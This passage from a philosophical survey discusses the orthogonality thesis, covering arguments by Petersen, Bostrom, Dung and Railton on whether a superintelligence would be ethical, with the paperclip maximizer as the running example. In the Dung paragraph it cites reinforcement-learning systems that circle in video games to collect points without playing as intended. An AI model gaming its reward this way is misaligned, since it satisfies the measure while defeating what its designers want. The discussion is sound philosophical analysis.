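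Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He concedes that his argument would fail if programmers could define a simple goal completely, for example by specifying the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip.

*Value convergence through rational inquiry* makes a narrower claim. It treats the paperclip goal as already complete, but holds that a machine with the goal "Improve human wellbeing" has to discover what wellbeing is. If there are facts about wellbeing, intelligent machines with this goal might agree about them, just as they would agree about chemistry. That is plausible, and Bostrom could accept it, because these machines were given their goal from the start.

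Others argue that goals and intelligence cannot be separated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This may show that intelligence must come with some values, but not that those values must be moral. For example, owls are clever hunters because of what they need, but their cleverness does not benefit mice.

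Dung points out that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a specified reward as it can, seems to count against this. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward. In some video games, systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing as the designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence whatever reward they chose.

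Dung reports Peter Railton's suggestion that the capacity to respond to evidence and the capacity to respond to what matters ethically may develop together, which Railton bases partly on research into psychopaths. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about the answer. If Railton is right and the caring usually develops too, we would have some reason to expect intelligent machines to behave better than Clippy. That would be a discovery about how minds learn, and it would not depend on whether Humeans are committed to any categorical requirement.
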